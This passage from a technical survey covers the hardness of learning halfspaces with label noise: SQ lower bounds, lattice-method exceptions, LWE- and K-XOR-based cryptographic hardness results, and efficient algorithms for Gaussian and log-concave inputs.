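The Tsybakov condition restricts how many inputs may have flip probabilities near one half, so one might hope that it excludes these instances. It does not, because so few of their labels are noisy. As the first section showed, a supervisor with flip probability η on a share ζ of inputs and zero elsewhere satisfies the condition if ζ ≤ A·(1/2 − η)^(α/(1−α)). Solving for the largest permitted cap gives

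η = 1/2 − (ζ/A)^((1−α)/α).

Nasser and Tiegel apply their lower bound with ζ = 2^(−(log d)^c). As d grows, ζ tends to zero and the noise cap η tends to one half. For any fixed A and α strictly between 0 and 1, efficient SQ algorithms therefore cannot beat guessing by more than a vanishing amount under Tsybakov noise.

The theorem applies only when d is large, but setting ζ to one in a million and A = 1 illustrates the formula. OPT is then below 0.00005%. An efficient SQ student cannot get its error below 49% for α = 3/4, or below 49.9999% for α = 1/2. For α = 1/4, this limit, written as a probability, differs from 0.5 only in the eighteenth decimal place.

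A larger α greatly reduces the number of examples needed when computation is unlimited, but it helps an efficient SQ student much less. Nasser and Tiegel show that the bound still tends to one half even if α approaches 1, provided it does so slowly enough as d grows. An efficient SQ student therefore has no counterpart to the η + ε guarantee for halfspaces under Tsybakov noise unless it knows something about the distribution of inputs.

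### When wrong labels are rare enough to avoid

In these hard instances, OPT is small but larger than any fixed power of 1/d once d is large. OPT cannot be much smaller, because the problem becomes easy when OPT is about log(d)/d. Nasser and Tiegel observe that the sample then contains a large enough subset with no wrong labels, and a student can run an algorithm for clean data on that subset.

Suppose d = 1,000 and OPT = ln(d)/d, or about 0.7%. A batch of 1,000 examples has no wrong labels with probability (1 − 0.0069)^1000, or about 1 in 1,000, so among several thousand batches at least one is very likely to be clean. A learner can use linear programming to look for a halfspace that fits each batch perfectly, then compare the resulting halfspaces on fresh examples. Higher accuracy requires larger batches. A batch of C·d examples is clean with probability about d^(−C), so the number of batches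 needed is polynomial in d for any fixed C, but at C = 10 it is about 10³⁰ here.

Very low noise is also easy for SQ algorithms. If a fraction OPT of the labels are wrong, the average of a query q with values between −1 and 1 changes by at most 2·OPT. When this is well below the tolerance, the student can treat the oracle's answers as if every label were correct. For example, an algorithm that learns from clean labels with tolerance 1/d³ also works with noisy labels if OPT is well below 1/d³.

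### Algorithms outside the model

An SQ lower bound is evidence about efficient algorithms in general only if the SQ model covers the best ones. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) still describes these bounds as the standard evidence of computational hardness for learning halfspaces with label noise. The bounds have also been good predictors of what later algorithms could achieve. For example, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* gives an algorithm for Gaussian inputs whose complexity qualitatively matches the SQ bound for that problem. But SQ bounds do not capture two well-known methods.

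Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, learns parity rules easily from clean labels, since each example is a linear equation (modulo 2) about which bits belong to the secret subset. For n = 50, a few more than 50 random examples normally determine the subset, whereas an SQ algorithm needs hundreds of billions of queries. But a few wrong labels ruin the method, because it relies on each equation being correct.

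The other is lattice basis reduction, such as the LLL algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, which finds short vectors in a grid of points. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses LLL to find a hidden direction v in m dimensions when ⟨v, x⟩ is always exactly +1 or −1 and the inputs are otherwise Gaussian. This takes only m + 1 samples. The best earlier efficient algorithms needed about m², and lower bounds for two other broad families of algorithms had suggested that this could not be improved.

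Diakonikolas and Kane (2021) independently found a similar algorithm in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*. It is easiest to follow when every ⟨v, x⟩ is an integer. Any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions satisfy a linear relation c₁x₁ + … + c_(m+1)x_(m+1) = 0, which the student can compute. The unknown integers ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ must satisfy the same relation, and LLL finds small integers that do. The student then knows ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ for every sample and can solve for v.

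This is close to the hard Massart instance, where every input's position along v is within two and a half band widths of a multiple of the spacing, whatever its label. If the bands had no width, the lattice method would find v and the student could read off the target from the positions of the labels along v, but SQ algorithms would still fail. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) extended the SQ bound for finding hidden directions to bands of zero width and noted that LLL outperforms every efficient SQ algorithm in such cases.

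The known lattice method is not guaranteed to work on the Massart instance because the bands are too wide. LLL finds only an approximately shortest vector, and its error can be exponential in the dimension, so the guarantee of Diakonikolas and Kane requires bands narrower than 2^(−Cm) for some large constant C. The parameters of Nasser and Tiegel give a width of e^(−Θ(m/L⁴)), where L = ln(1/ζ) and ζ bounds the share of inputs in the outer region. When ζ is small, this is much wider than the guarantee allows.

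Zadik and colleagues stress that both exceptions rely on exact algebraic structure and fail under noise as small as one over a polynomial in the dimension. They consider lower bounds for restricted families of algorithms meaningful, but advise care with nearly noiseless problems. One version of the hidden-direction problem is provably hard with noise of one over a polynomial, under a standard assumption about lattices. The bands in the Massart instance are narrower than that noise level but too wide for the known LLL guarantee, so neither result settles whether a cleverer lattice method could find v.

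In 2021, Diakonikolas and Kane wrote that SQ bounds were the only known evidence that learning Massart halfspaces is hard, apart from a bound for low-degree polynomial tests that follows from them. They asked for a reduction, a proof that any efficient algorithm, SQ or not, that gets far enough below the cap would also solve a problem widely believed to be intractable. A later reduction from Learning with Errors, a problem about noisy linear equations, covers errors below a constant times η, but not every error below η.

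## Hardness for all polynomial-time algorithms, from lattice problems

To rule out every polynomial-time learner, SQ or not, theorists have to assume that some other problem is hard. Nobody knows how to use the natural assumption, P ≠ NP, here. Daniely (2015) explains in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* that the NP-hardness proofs for halfspaces cover only proper learners, which must output a halfspace, and not learners that may output any efficiently computable rule. Hardness results for the latter instead rely on problems that seem hard on random instances, as cryptography does.

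Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) proved the first result of this kind for Massart noise in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, assuming that Learning with Errors (LWE) is hard.

### Learning with Errors

An LWE problem has a secret vector s of n whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each sample consists of a uniformly random vector x of the same kind and the number

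y = ⟨x, s⟩ + z (mod q),

where z is a small random error and "mod q" means the remainder after division by q. With q = 97, s = (12, 50, 7) and x = (3, 90, 41), the inner product is 4,823, which leaves a remainder of 70. An error of 2 makes y = 72. The task is to tell such samples from pairs in which y is a random number unrelated to x. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would find s from little more than n samples.

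Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that q is at most a fixed power of n and that the errors follow a discrete Gaussian of width c√n, for a large constant c. They also assume that, for every β < 1, no algorithm using 2^O(n^β) time and samples can tell the two cases apart with even a 2^(−O(n^β)) advantage over guessing. The best known algorithms for LWE with these parameters take time 2^O(n).

Whether the assumption can hold depends on the width of the errors. In 2011, Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge found an algorithm that handles errors of width n^a in roughly 2^(n^(2a)) time. For a = 0.4 that is 2^(n^0.8), which would contradict the assumption, but at a width of √n the time is about 2^n, which would not.

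Part of the evidence that LWE is hard comes from lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and GapSVP is the problem of approximating the length of its shortest nonzero vector. Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005 and proved that an efficient LWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating GapSVP within a polynomial factor on every lattice. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* (2024 version) states the conjecture that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm achieves such an approximation, and LWE is hard if this conjecture is true.

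*Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013) gave the first reduction without the quantum step for moduli of polynomial size. But it starts from lattices of only about √n dimensions, where known algorithms solve the problem in time 2^O(√n), so it cannot support the assumption for β above one half. The evidence for the stronger assumption is the quantum reduction and the failure of attacks so far.

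### What the theorem rules out

Under this assumption, learning halfspaces in N dimensions is hard when the labels have Massart noise with a small constant cap η. No polynomial-time algorithm achieves a label error below a certain constant times η, even if it may output any efficiently computable hypothesis. For any constant ζ > 0, this holds even if OPT is at most 2^(−(log N)^(1−ζ)).

The detailed version sets the cap η to 1/3. It shows that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a Massart supervisor with this cap and a tiny OPT from a source of labels on which every hypothesis has error at least cη. Diakonikolas and colleagues say only that c is small.

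Up to that constant, no efficient learner can beat the 2019 algorithm's η + ε. Unlike the SQ bounds, the theorem covers Gaussian elimination, lattice basis reduction and methods not yet invented.

### From equations to labelled examples

The proof turns LWE samples into labelled examples that closely resemble the SQ-hard instances of Diakonikolas and Kane, with the LWE secret as the hidden direction.

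The first step makes the problem continuous, using existing techniques. One of them replaces the secret with a longer one whose entries are all +1 or −1. If the original secret has 100 entries and q = 100⁵, the new one needs at least about 6,600. Adding a little Gaussian noise to x and y then turns their whole-number values into continuous ones. After division by q, x is uniform on [0, 1)ⁿ, and y is ⟨x, s⟩ plus a small error, modulo 1. This error can be made smaller than any chosen power of 1/n by taking q to be a high enough power of n.

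The second step is rejection sampling, which discards samples with unsuitable values. For each sample it keeps, the reduction multiplies x by a small fixed spacing b, then shifts every coordinate by a random multiple of b, with probabilities that make the result x′ look Gaussian. Since every entry of s is +1 or −1, the shifts change the inner product with s only by multiples of b. Ignoring the error in y, ⟨x′, s⟩ is therefore b·y plus a multiple of b.

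For example, let s = (1, −1, 1), b = 0.5 and x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.9), so that y = 0.4. Multiplying x by b gives (0.1, 0.35, 0.45), and shifts of 0.5, −1 and 0.5 give x′ = (0.6, −0.65, 0.95). Then ⟨x′, s⟩ = 2.2, which is 0.2 plus four times 0.5. If the reduction keeps only samples with y = 0.4, every x′ lies on one of a set of equally spaced slices perpendicular to s. But if y is unrelated to x, selecting samples by y does not affect x, and x′ follows an ordinary Gaussian in every direction.

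The third step adds the labels. For each new example, the reduction chooses the label +1 with probability 1 − η′ and −1 with probability η′, where η′ is a constant fraction of η. It looks for an LWE sample with y slightly above 0 for a positive example and slightly above 1/2 for a negative one. The negative slices therefore start out halfway between the positive ones.

No sample has y exactly equal to a given number, so the reduction accepts a short range of values and gives each its own spacing. Measured along s, a positive example with parameter k, between 0 and w, lies on slices at positions k + i(t + k) for whole numbers i. (The paper calls the width ε, which here denotes the allowed error.) This equals it + (i + 1)k, so as k runs from 0 to w, slice i spreads into a band of width (i + 1)w. The bands get wider with distance from the centre, which creates three regions on each side:

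- Up to a distance of about t²/(2w), the bands are narrower than t/2, and positive and negative bands do not overlap.
- From there to about t²/w, they overlap, but gaps remain between the positive bands.
- Beyond t²/w, the positive bands cover everything.

The target is +1 on the positive bands and −1 in the gaps between them. As in the SQ instances, labels are wrong only outside the central region, where negative examples are rare enough that +1 is still the more likely label. OPT is therefore at most the Gaussian probability of falling outside the central region.

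The target changes sign only about t/w times, so it is the sign of a polynomial of degree O(t/w). Mapping each input to its monomials, as in the SQ construction, turns the target into a halfspace.

### Cutting out the ambiguous inputs

The errors in LWE create a flaw in the construction so far. They blur each example's position along s, so the density of each band falls gradually to zero at its edges. In the central region, these edges lie in empty space, and the overlap between labels is negligible. In the second region, the edge of a positive band can lie inside a negative band. Somewhere along that edge, the densities of positive and negative examples are equal, so an input there is equally likely to have either label. No Massart supervisor with a cap below one half can produce such an input.

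Diakonikolas and colleagues cut slots out of the negative bands wherever a positive band has an edge. The reduction makes a slot by rejecting the values of y that would put negative examples there. Each rejected value removes a position from every negative band, not only the one containing the edge. But the slots are narrow, and together they remove only a small constant fraction of the allowed values.

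A Gaussian error can fall outside any slot of finite width, so some overlap remains. This overlap is so rare, however, that a learner could hardly tell the generated sample from one with true Massart noise.

A good learner would now solve LWE as follows.

1. Convert the given samples into labelled examples and list their monomials.
2. Run the learner on some of the examples.
3. Measure the label error of its hypothesis on the rest.
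4. Answer "LWE" if the error is clearly below η′, and "random" otherwise.

If the samples come from LWE, the examples satisfy the Massart condition with cap η and a tiny OPT, so a learner whose error is well below a constant times η passes the test. If y is random, the inputs are Gaussian and almost independent of the labels. Every hypothesis then has label error of about η′ or more, because it can do no better than always answer +1.

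### Why the assumption has to be so strong

This argument needs a stronger assumption than the one that often suffices in cryptography, which is that no polynomial-time algorithm solves LWE. The final halfspace has N coordinates, where N is about n^(t/w), and the learner's running time is polynomial in N. The construction works only if t is below about 1/√n, so the central region extends at most about (t/w)/√n standard deviations. For OPT to be small, the degree t/w must exceed √n, and then N exceeds 2^√n. If an algorithm could solve LWE in time 2^√n, the argument would prove nothing.

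In the actual proof, the degree is about n^(1−0.2ζ) and OPT is about exp(−n^(1−0.8ζ)). Time polynomial in N is then close to 2^(n^(1−0.2ζ)), so if ζ is small, the assumption has to hold for β close to 1.

The known 2^O(n) algorithms for LWE can therefore recognise these instances in quasi-polynomial time, N^((log N)^a) for a small constant a. The theorem leaves open whether Massart halfspaces have a learner that fast. Diakonikolas and colleagues think that ruling out such a learner would take substantially new ideas.

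The theorem is also purely asymptotic. For ζ = 1/2, ignoring constants, N is larger than 2^n until n reaches about 5 × 10¹⁷. For smaller n, a learner with time polynomial in N could solve LWE by brute force, so the proof implies nothing about halfspaces of practical dimension.

### Caps near one half

Nobody seems to have proved a comparable result for caps near 1/2. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that Massart and Nédélec's original definition allowed a cap of exactly 1/2, and Nasser and Tiegel's SQ bound covers that case. The LWE theorem requires η < 1/2, and its bound is a small constant times η, so the bound stays well below 1/2 as η rises.

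Part of the loss comes from the overlapping bands, which also weakened the SQ bound of Diakonikolas and Kane. Just beyond the point where the positive bands close up, some inputs lie in one positive band but two negative ones, which limits η′ to 32% for a cap of 49%. Even with no other losses, this construction could not rule out an efficient learner with a label error of 40% at that cap.

Diakonikolas and colleagues left open whether the constant can be raised to 1. So for supervisor B, whose cap is 49%, the evidence that efficient learners cannot get noticeably below the cap still comes only from SQ bounds.

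### Adversarial label noise

The known hardness results are stronger for adversarial label noise, where efficient learners cannot do noticeably better than guessing even when some halfspace fits almost all the labels.

Daniely, whose SQ bound the previous section mentioned, also proved a bound for all efficient algorithms. It relies on an assumption about random K-XOR formulas. Each constraint in a formula picks K of n true-or-false variables, negates some of them, and requires an odd number of the results to be true. If there are many random constraints, even the best assignment satisfies only about half of them. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell such a formula from one in which some assignment satisfies almost all constraints, or at least a fixed fraction greater than one half. The problem is hard only if some constraints fail, because Gaussian elimination can find an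 assignment that satisfies all of them when one exists.

The reduction to learning flips a random half of the required parities, then uses each constraint as an input and its required parity as the label. A hidden assignment that satisfies nearly all constraints then predicts nearly all labels. If the formula is random, the labels are fair coin tosses. A learner that has seen polynomially many labels returns a hypothesis with a short description, and no such hypothesis can fit a much larger set of coin tosses noticeably better than chance. An efficient weak learner would therefore distinguish formulas with such an assignment from random ones.

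Under Daniely's first assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of 1/2 − 1/N^c, for any c > 0, even when OPT is below an arbitrarily small constant. A stronger assumption, in which K grows as a power of log n, extends this result to values of OPT that shrink as N grows. Both results hold when all inputs are strings of +1s and −1s and nearly all of them have a reasonable margin. Under Massart noise, by contrast, a margin is enough for efficient algorithms to reach error η + ε.

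The evidence for these assumptions is indirect. The best known algorithms need about n^(K/2) constraints, far more than the assumptions provide when K is large, and several broad families of algorithms provably fail with slightly fewer than n^(K/2). But assumptions about random instances can turn out to be false. Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz based an earlier version of this method on a more speculative assumption, which other researchers refuted about a year later.

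*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) bases hardness on lattice problems instead of random formulas. It appeared at the same time as the LWE result for Massart noise and uses a similar construction. The reduction starts from a continuous version of LWE with Gaussian inputs, which earlier work had connected to GapSVP and to SIVP, the problem of finding a full set of short independent vectors in a lattice. It takes positive examples from samples with y near 0 and an equal number of negative examples from samples with y near 1/2. If y is random, the labels are fair coin tosses and no learner can beat guessing, so a learner that does noticeably better on LWE samples would distinguish the two cases.

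Tiegel's bands have equal width, never overlap, and alternate between the labels indefinitely. The target polynomial has only finitely many roots, so it assigns the same label to every input beyond its largest root. About half of those inputs therefore have the wrong label with probability 1. They are extremely rare, but a flip probability of 1 violates every Massart cap. Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this violation by widening the bands until they merge and by making negative labels rare, which lowers the error they can rule out from one half to a constant times η.

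| Work | Noise | Problem assumed hard | Label error ruled out | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Massart, constant cap η | LWE, in time 2^(n^β) for every β < 1 | Below a constant times η | 2^(−(log N)^(1−ζ)), any ζ > 0 |
| Daniely | Adversarial label noise | Random K-XOR, in polynomial time | 1/2 − 1/N^c, any c > 0 | 2^(−(log N)^(1−ν)), any ν > 0 |
| Tiegel | Adversarial label noise | GapSVP or SIVP, in subexponential time | 1/2 − 1/poly(N) | exp(−(log N)^(1−c)), 0 < c < 1 |

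### The assumptions in December 2026

Several results from the autumn of 2026 are relevant to these assumptions. The LWE assumption concerns classical algorithms, polynomial moduli, errors of width c√n, and independent random vectors x. LWE with independent vectors is called unstructured. Cryptographic standards often use structured variants such as Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in which algebraic relations between the vectors make computation faster.

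In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The LWE assumption does not depend on this hypothesis. Some lower bounds for lattice problems did, but they were for approximation factors barely above 1, whereas the reduction to LWE uses polynomial factors. Daniely's assumption is also unaffected, since it rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

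The new algorithm might still help to attack LWE directly. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition that ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, applies it to Ring-LWE with binary secrets. The attack represents the problem as a network of M logical connections and takes time 2^O(M/√(log M)). For large M, M/√(log M) is greater than M^β for every β < 1, so the attack would not contradict the assumption even if the network had only n connections. M also grows with the number of bits needed to write down an error. Errors of width √n need about (log₂ n)/2 bits, which makes the bound on the running time worse than 2^n.

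Han, Gao and Hu's September 2026 paper, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, does give an algorithm for unstructured LWE, which runs in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) in two settings. The first has a polynomial modulus and errors narrower than any fixed power of n. The second allows errors of polynomial width but requires a modulus that grows faster than any polynomial. Neither setting covers the Massart reduction, which needs a polynomial modulus and errors of width c√n.

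Even if the new algorithm extended to the reduction's parameters, it would not refute the assumption. Its running time is subexponential in the sense that the exponent grows more slowly than n, but it exceeds 2^(n^β) for every β < 1 once n is large. For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the running time is about 2^381,000, compared with 2^251,000 for β = 0.9.

Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which use structured lattices, in quasi-polynomial time, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic reported no improvement in classical attacks on mainstream lattice cryptosystems or in quantum attacks on unstructured ones. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm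 exploits algebraic structure that generic lattices lack. A fast algorithm for unstructured LWE would also threaten the structured variants, but the converse does not hold. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes generic LWE as apparently still unbroken.

Two recent claims would have gone further if they had been correct. In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for approximating GapSVP within a factor of about n^4.5, but withdrew the claim after a bug was found (Aaronson, 2024, *That IACR preprint*). In August 2026, another preprint claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely tied to lattice problems. The newsletter post *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, by fprox, lists a refutation of that claim.

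A correct quantum algorithm for general lattices would remove the main theoretical support for LWE's hardness, because Regev's reduction is quantum. It might let a quantum computer recognise the hard instances, but it would not give a classical learner for Massart halfspaces.

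## What known input distributions make possible

The proofs of the lower bounds in the last two sections depend on being able to choose any distribution of inputs. In the hard Massart instances, the inputs lie in narrow bands along a secret direction. The proofs then replace each input with its list of monomials, which maps the inputs onto a thin curved surface in a space with many more coordinates. Neither step is possible when the inputs are Gaussian, because a Gaussian has no gaps in any direction and assigns zero probability to such a surface.

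Log-concave distributions, such as the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a ball or a cube, rule out the same constructions. The logarithm of their density is concave, so the density has a single peak and no gaps. If such a distribution has mean zero and variance one in every direction, the share of inputs on which two halfspaces through the origin disagree is roughly proportional to the angle between their weight vectors. A supervisor can then mislead the student only through the labels. If the noise cap is below one half and the hyperplane passes through the origin, an efficient student can still reach OPT + ε.

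Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm of this kind in 2015, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a noise cap of about one in a million. A 2016 algorithm handled any cap below one half and any log-concave distribution, but its running time was doubly exponential in 1/β. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions*, reduced the running time to a polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/β.

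### A loss that changes only near the hyperplane

Minimising a convex loss can fail even when the input distribution is known. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian in the plane and the correct label is +1 above the horizontal axis. The supervisor flips 45% of the labels in the upper left and lower right quadrants and none in the other two. The simplest convex loss is −y⟨w, x⟩, with w of length at most 1. Its minimiser points in the direction of the average of y·x, which is 39° from the target and gives a target error of 22%. More data would not help. Under any decreasing convex loss, a misclassified example far from the hyperplane influences w at least as much as one near it, so a supervisor can tilt the result by placing errors far away.

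Diakonikolas and colleagues used a non-convex loss instead. For w of length 1, the loss on an example (x, y) is

1 / (1 + e^(y⟨w, x⟩/σ)).

For small σ, this is close to 1 when w disagrees with the label and close to 0 when it agrees, and it changes quickly only within a distance of order σ from the hyperplane. The average loss is therefore a smoothed version of the label error. Gradient descent on a non-convex loss may stop at a stationary point, where the slope is zero, that is not the minimum. Any stationary point is good enough here, because each one lies within a small angle of w* or −w*. The student can tell the two cases apart by measuring label error on fresh examples.

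The reason is visible in a drawing of the plane that contains w and w*, with w pointing straight up and w* tilted to its left by an angle θ. The hyperplane of w is then a horizontal line. In a narrow band around this line, the correct label is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, except near the centre. A gradient step moves w towards inputs labelled +1 and away from inputs labelled −1, so correct labels on both sides turn w left, towards w*. Wrong labels turn it right, but the average pull at each input keeps the direction it would have without noise and at least a fraction β of the strength.

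Some inputs near the centre turn w away from w* because their height, however small, determines their correct label. They are few, and their sideways pull is weak because it is proportional to their distance from the centre. Suppose θ = 10°, the inputs follow a standard Gaussian, and the band extends 0.01 on either side of the line. If the supervisor flips 45% of the helpful labels and none of the harmful ones, the average helpful pull is still about 0.08, while the harmful pull is about 0.0002.

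This argument needs the density of the input distribution to satisfy two bounds in every two-dimensional projection. A positive lower bound around the centre ensures that the band contains enough helpful inputs, and an upper bound everywhere ensures that the band contains few harmful ones. Without such conditions, all the inputs in the band could be harmful. An earlier lower-bound construction shows that for any loss function, some distribution produces stationary points far from the target.

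For log-concave inputs, the algorithm reaches a target error of ε, and so a label error of at most OPT + ε, with about d/(β¹⁰ε⁴) examples, ignoring logarithms. ERM needs only about d/(β²ε). The factor 1/β¹⁰ is 10 billion for supervisor A and about 10¹⁷ for supervisor B, so the guarantee is far from practical when the noise cap is near one half. But the cap affects only how much data and computation learning takes, whereas in the distribution-free setting it also limits the accuracy. The method also works when flip probabilities approach one half near the target's hyperplane.

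### Proving that a candidate is wrong

This method fails under Tsybakov noise because the labels that should correct w may become less reliable as the band narrows. If their flip probabilities approach one half fast enough, the helpful pull can become weaker than the harmful pull.

In June 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced a different approach, which searches for proof that a candidate w is not the target. For any weighting T(x) ≥ 0, the target satisfies

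average of T(x)·y·⟨w*, x⟩ = average of T(x)·(1 − 2η(x))·|⟨w*, x⟩| ≥ 0,

because no flip probability exceeds one half. If a weighting makes the same average negative for w, then w cannot be the target. Such a weighting, called a certificate, exists for every wrong candidate. One example is the weighting that equals 1 where w and w* disagree and 0 elsewhere. The student cannot compute this one without knowing w*, so it has to search a simpler family of weightings.

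A narrow band around the hyperplane of w is too simple to serve as a certificate, because even with correct labels, slightly more than half of the band lies where w and w* agree, which makes the average positive. The June algorithm therefore weighted the points in the band by the square of a polynomial, which can give more weight to the region where w and w* disagree. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, finds a suitable polynomial. Each certificate then supplies a loss function for updating w. Because w* has a low loss under all of these functions, enough updates lead to a candidate that no certificate rules out. This candidate must be close to w*.

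The polynomials have degree of order log²(1/ε)/α², and the number of examples the student needs is about d raised to that degree. This is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows with a power of log(1/ε). It was still a large improvement on the only earlier method, which treated the noise as adversarial and had an exponent polynomial in 1/ε^(1/α), even for Gaussian inputs. But certificates built from polynomials need a degree of at least order log(1/ε), so they could not lead to a polynomial-time algorithm.

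*A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* replaced the polynomial with a sharp cutoff. In the picture above, w predicts +1 for inputs just above its line, but the correct label is −1 for those far enough to the right. A weighting that keeps only that part of the band therefore isolates inputs that w gets wrong. In d dimensions, "right" is an unknown direction v perpendicular to w, so the student has to find about d numbers instead of the roughly d^k coefficients of a degree-k polynomial.

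To find v, the algorithm first divides each input's sideways position by its height above the hyperplane of w. Suppose w* is tilted by 45°, and two inputs both lie 0.15 to the right, at heights of 0.1 and 0.3. The correct labels are −1 and +1, so a cutoff at a fixed sideways position cannot separate them. After the division, their positions are 1.5 and 0.5, and a cutoff at 1 separates them. The same cutoff works at every height, so the rescaled problem is again to learn a halfspace under Tsybakov noise.

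The algorithm starts with a guess for v that is at least slightly correlated with the correct direction. At each step, it either obtains a certificate from v or uses the data to find a change to v that increases the correlation. With a random first guess, it uses (d/ε)^O(1/α) examples. For log-concave inputs, a better first guess reduces this to poly(d)·(A/ε)^O(1/α²). Some such growth in 1/α is unavoidable even with unlimited computation. For a fixed α, however, an efficient student can identify the target to any accuracy, whereas without assumptions about the inputs, no efficient SQ student can do noticeably better than guessing.

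### Halfspaces far from balanced

The results so far are for hyperplanes through the origin. The earlier trick of adding a constant coordinate does not extend them to other hyperplanes, because the enlarged inputs are no longer Gaussian.

Let κ be the share of inputs on the smaller side of the target's hyperplane. (Papers often call this γ, but here γ denotes the margin.) When κ is small, the supervisor can hide the hyperplane's direction with very little noise. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the correct label is +1 only for the 1% of inputs that lie more than 2.33 from the origin in one direction. The supervisor makes no errors on the half of the inputs on that side of the origin and flips labels on the other half at a rate of about 6.7%, chosen so that the average of y·x is exactly zero in every direction, as it would be if the labels were unrelated to the inputs. If the hyperplane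 passes through the origin, the average cannot be zero in the direction of w*, because each input contributes at least β·|⟨w*, x⟩| to it.

A student could still detect this supervisor by averaging y times a suitable quadratic polynomial. But *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) proved that a supervisor with a constant cap below one half can make such averages uninformative for all polynomials of degree up to roughly log(1/κ). This is possible because a low-degree polynomial with average zero cannot be positive on only a tiny share of inputs, so none has the same sign as the target everywhere. Any SQ algorithm that reaches OPT + ε therefore needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance so fine that simulating one query takes d^Ω(log(1/κ)) examples.

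Their algorithm also uses certificates and has a matching complexity of d^O(log(1/κ))·poly(1/ε). Up to a constant factor, multiplying a standard Gaussian density by e^⟨v, x⟩ moves its centre to v, so a suitable v puts most of the weight on the small side of the hyperplane. Finding v directly is a hard non-convex problem, so the algorithm replaces the exponential with the square of a polynomial of degree about log(1/κ). If κ is below ε, the algorithm is unnecessary because a constant classifier is accurate enough.

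In the 6.7% example, the errors are far from the hyperplane, where one might expect a careful labeller to be most reliable. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* studies supervisors whose errors become rarer with distance from the hyperplane, even if only very slowly and even if labels at the hyperplane are coin tosses. For these supervisors, the student can estimate the hyperplane's direction by averaging the inputs that have the rarer label. This takes about d/κ examples, the same as with correct labels, and is accurate enough to reach OPT + ε when κ is close to ε. Searching for the threshold takes about 1/ε² more examples.

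The same method does badly under random classification noise. With κ = 1% and 10% of labels flipped everywhere, 92% of the examples with the rarer label are mislabeled, and most of those lie near the origin. They shrink the length of the rarer label's average from 2.67 to 0.20. Known efficient algorithms for random noise need about d/ε² examples when κ is close to ε, and an SQ lower bound suggests that this is unavoidable. The paper proposes getting the direction from a separate set of labels whose errors cluster near the hyperplane, and using the labels with random noise only to refine it. In high dimensions, the number of labels with random noise needed then falls to about d/ε.

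### A cap of one half

When the noise cap is exactly one half, the supervisor may label some inputs by coin toss, as annotators sometimes do with examples they find hard. The student cannot recover the target there, so the goal is a label error of OPT + ε. With unlimited computation, about d/ε² examples are enough. The Massart noise algorithms above give no guarantee at this cap, because they are designed to recover w* and the resources they need grow without limit as β approaches zero.

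Diakonikolas and colleagues gave an algorithm for Gaussian inputs that uses d^O(log(1/ε)) examples. They proved that, whatever the noise, the labels correlate with some polynomial of degree about log(1/ε), unless a constant answer is already good enough. The algorithm averages the product of the label and each monomial up to that degree, and uses these averages to find a small subspace that contains a noticeable part of w*. It then uses a random direction in this subspace to improve its current guess. It needs poly(1/ε) good picks in a row, so repeated attempts add a factor of 2^poly(1/ε) to the running time.

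The matching SQ lower bound, d^Ω(log(1/ε)), holds even for hyperplanes through the origin. In the hard case, the supervisor labels points by coin toss except in a thin strip that does not contain the origin. Within the strip, the target is an unbalanced halfspace, and the supervisor can hide its direction as before.

Adversarial label noise is much harder than this for Gaussian inputs, with an SQ complexity of d^Θ(1/ε²), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. For d = 100 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants in the exponents, that is about 10⁸⁰⁰, compared with about 10⁶ for the easier problem. Without assumptions about the inputs, the two problems are equally hard for SQ algorithms.

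As the noise rate approaches one half, the running time grows polynomially in 1/β if the hyperplane passes through the origin. For unbalanced halfspaces, the 2021 algorithm's running time grows quasi-polynomially in 1/β, and Diakonikolas and colleagues left open whether this is necessary.

### Checking the assumptions

All these guarantees fail if the inputs or the noise do not match the assumptions, and the student cannot fully verify the assumptions. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) points out that no algorithm can test whether an arbitrary distribution is close to Gaussian in total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. For example, someone could draw a huge list of points from a Gaussian and then sample only from that list. A student with a modest sample would not notice the difference.

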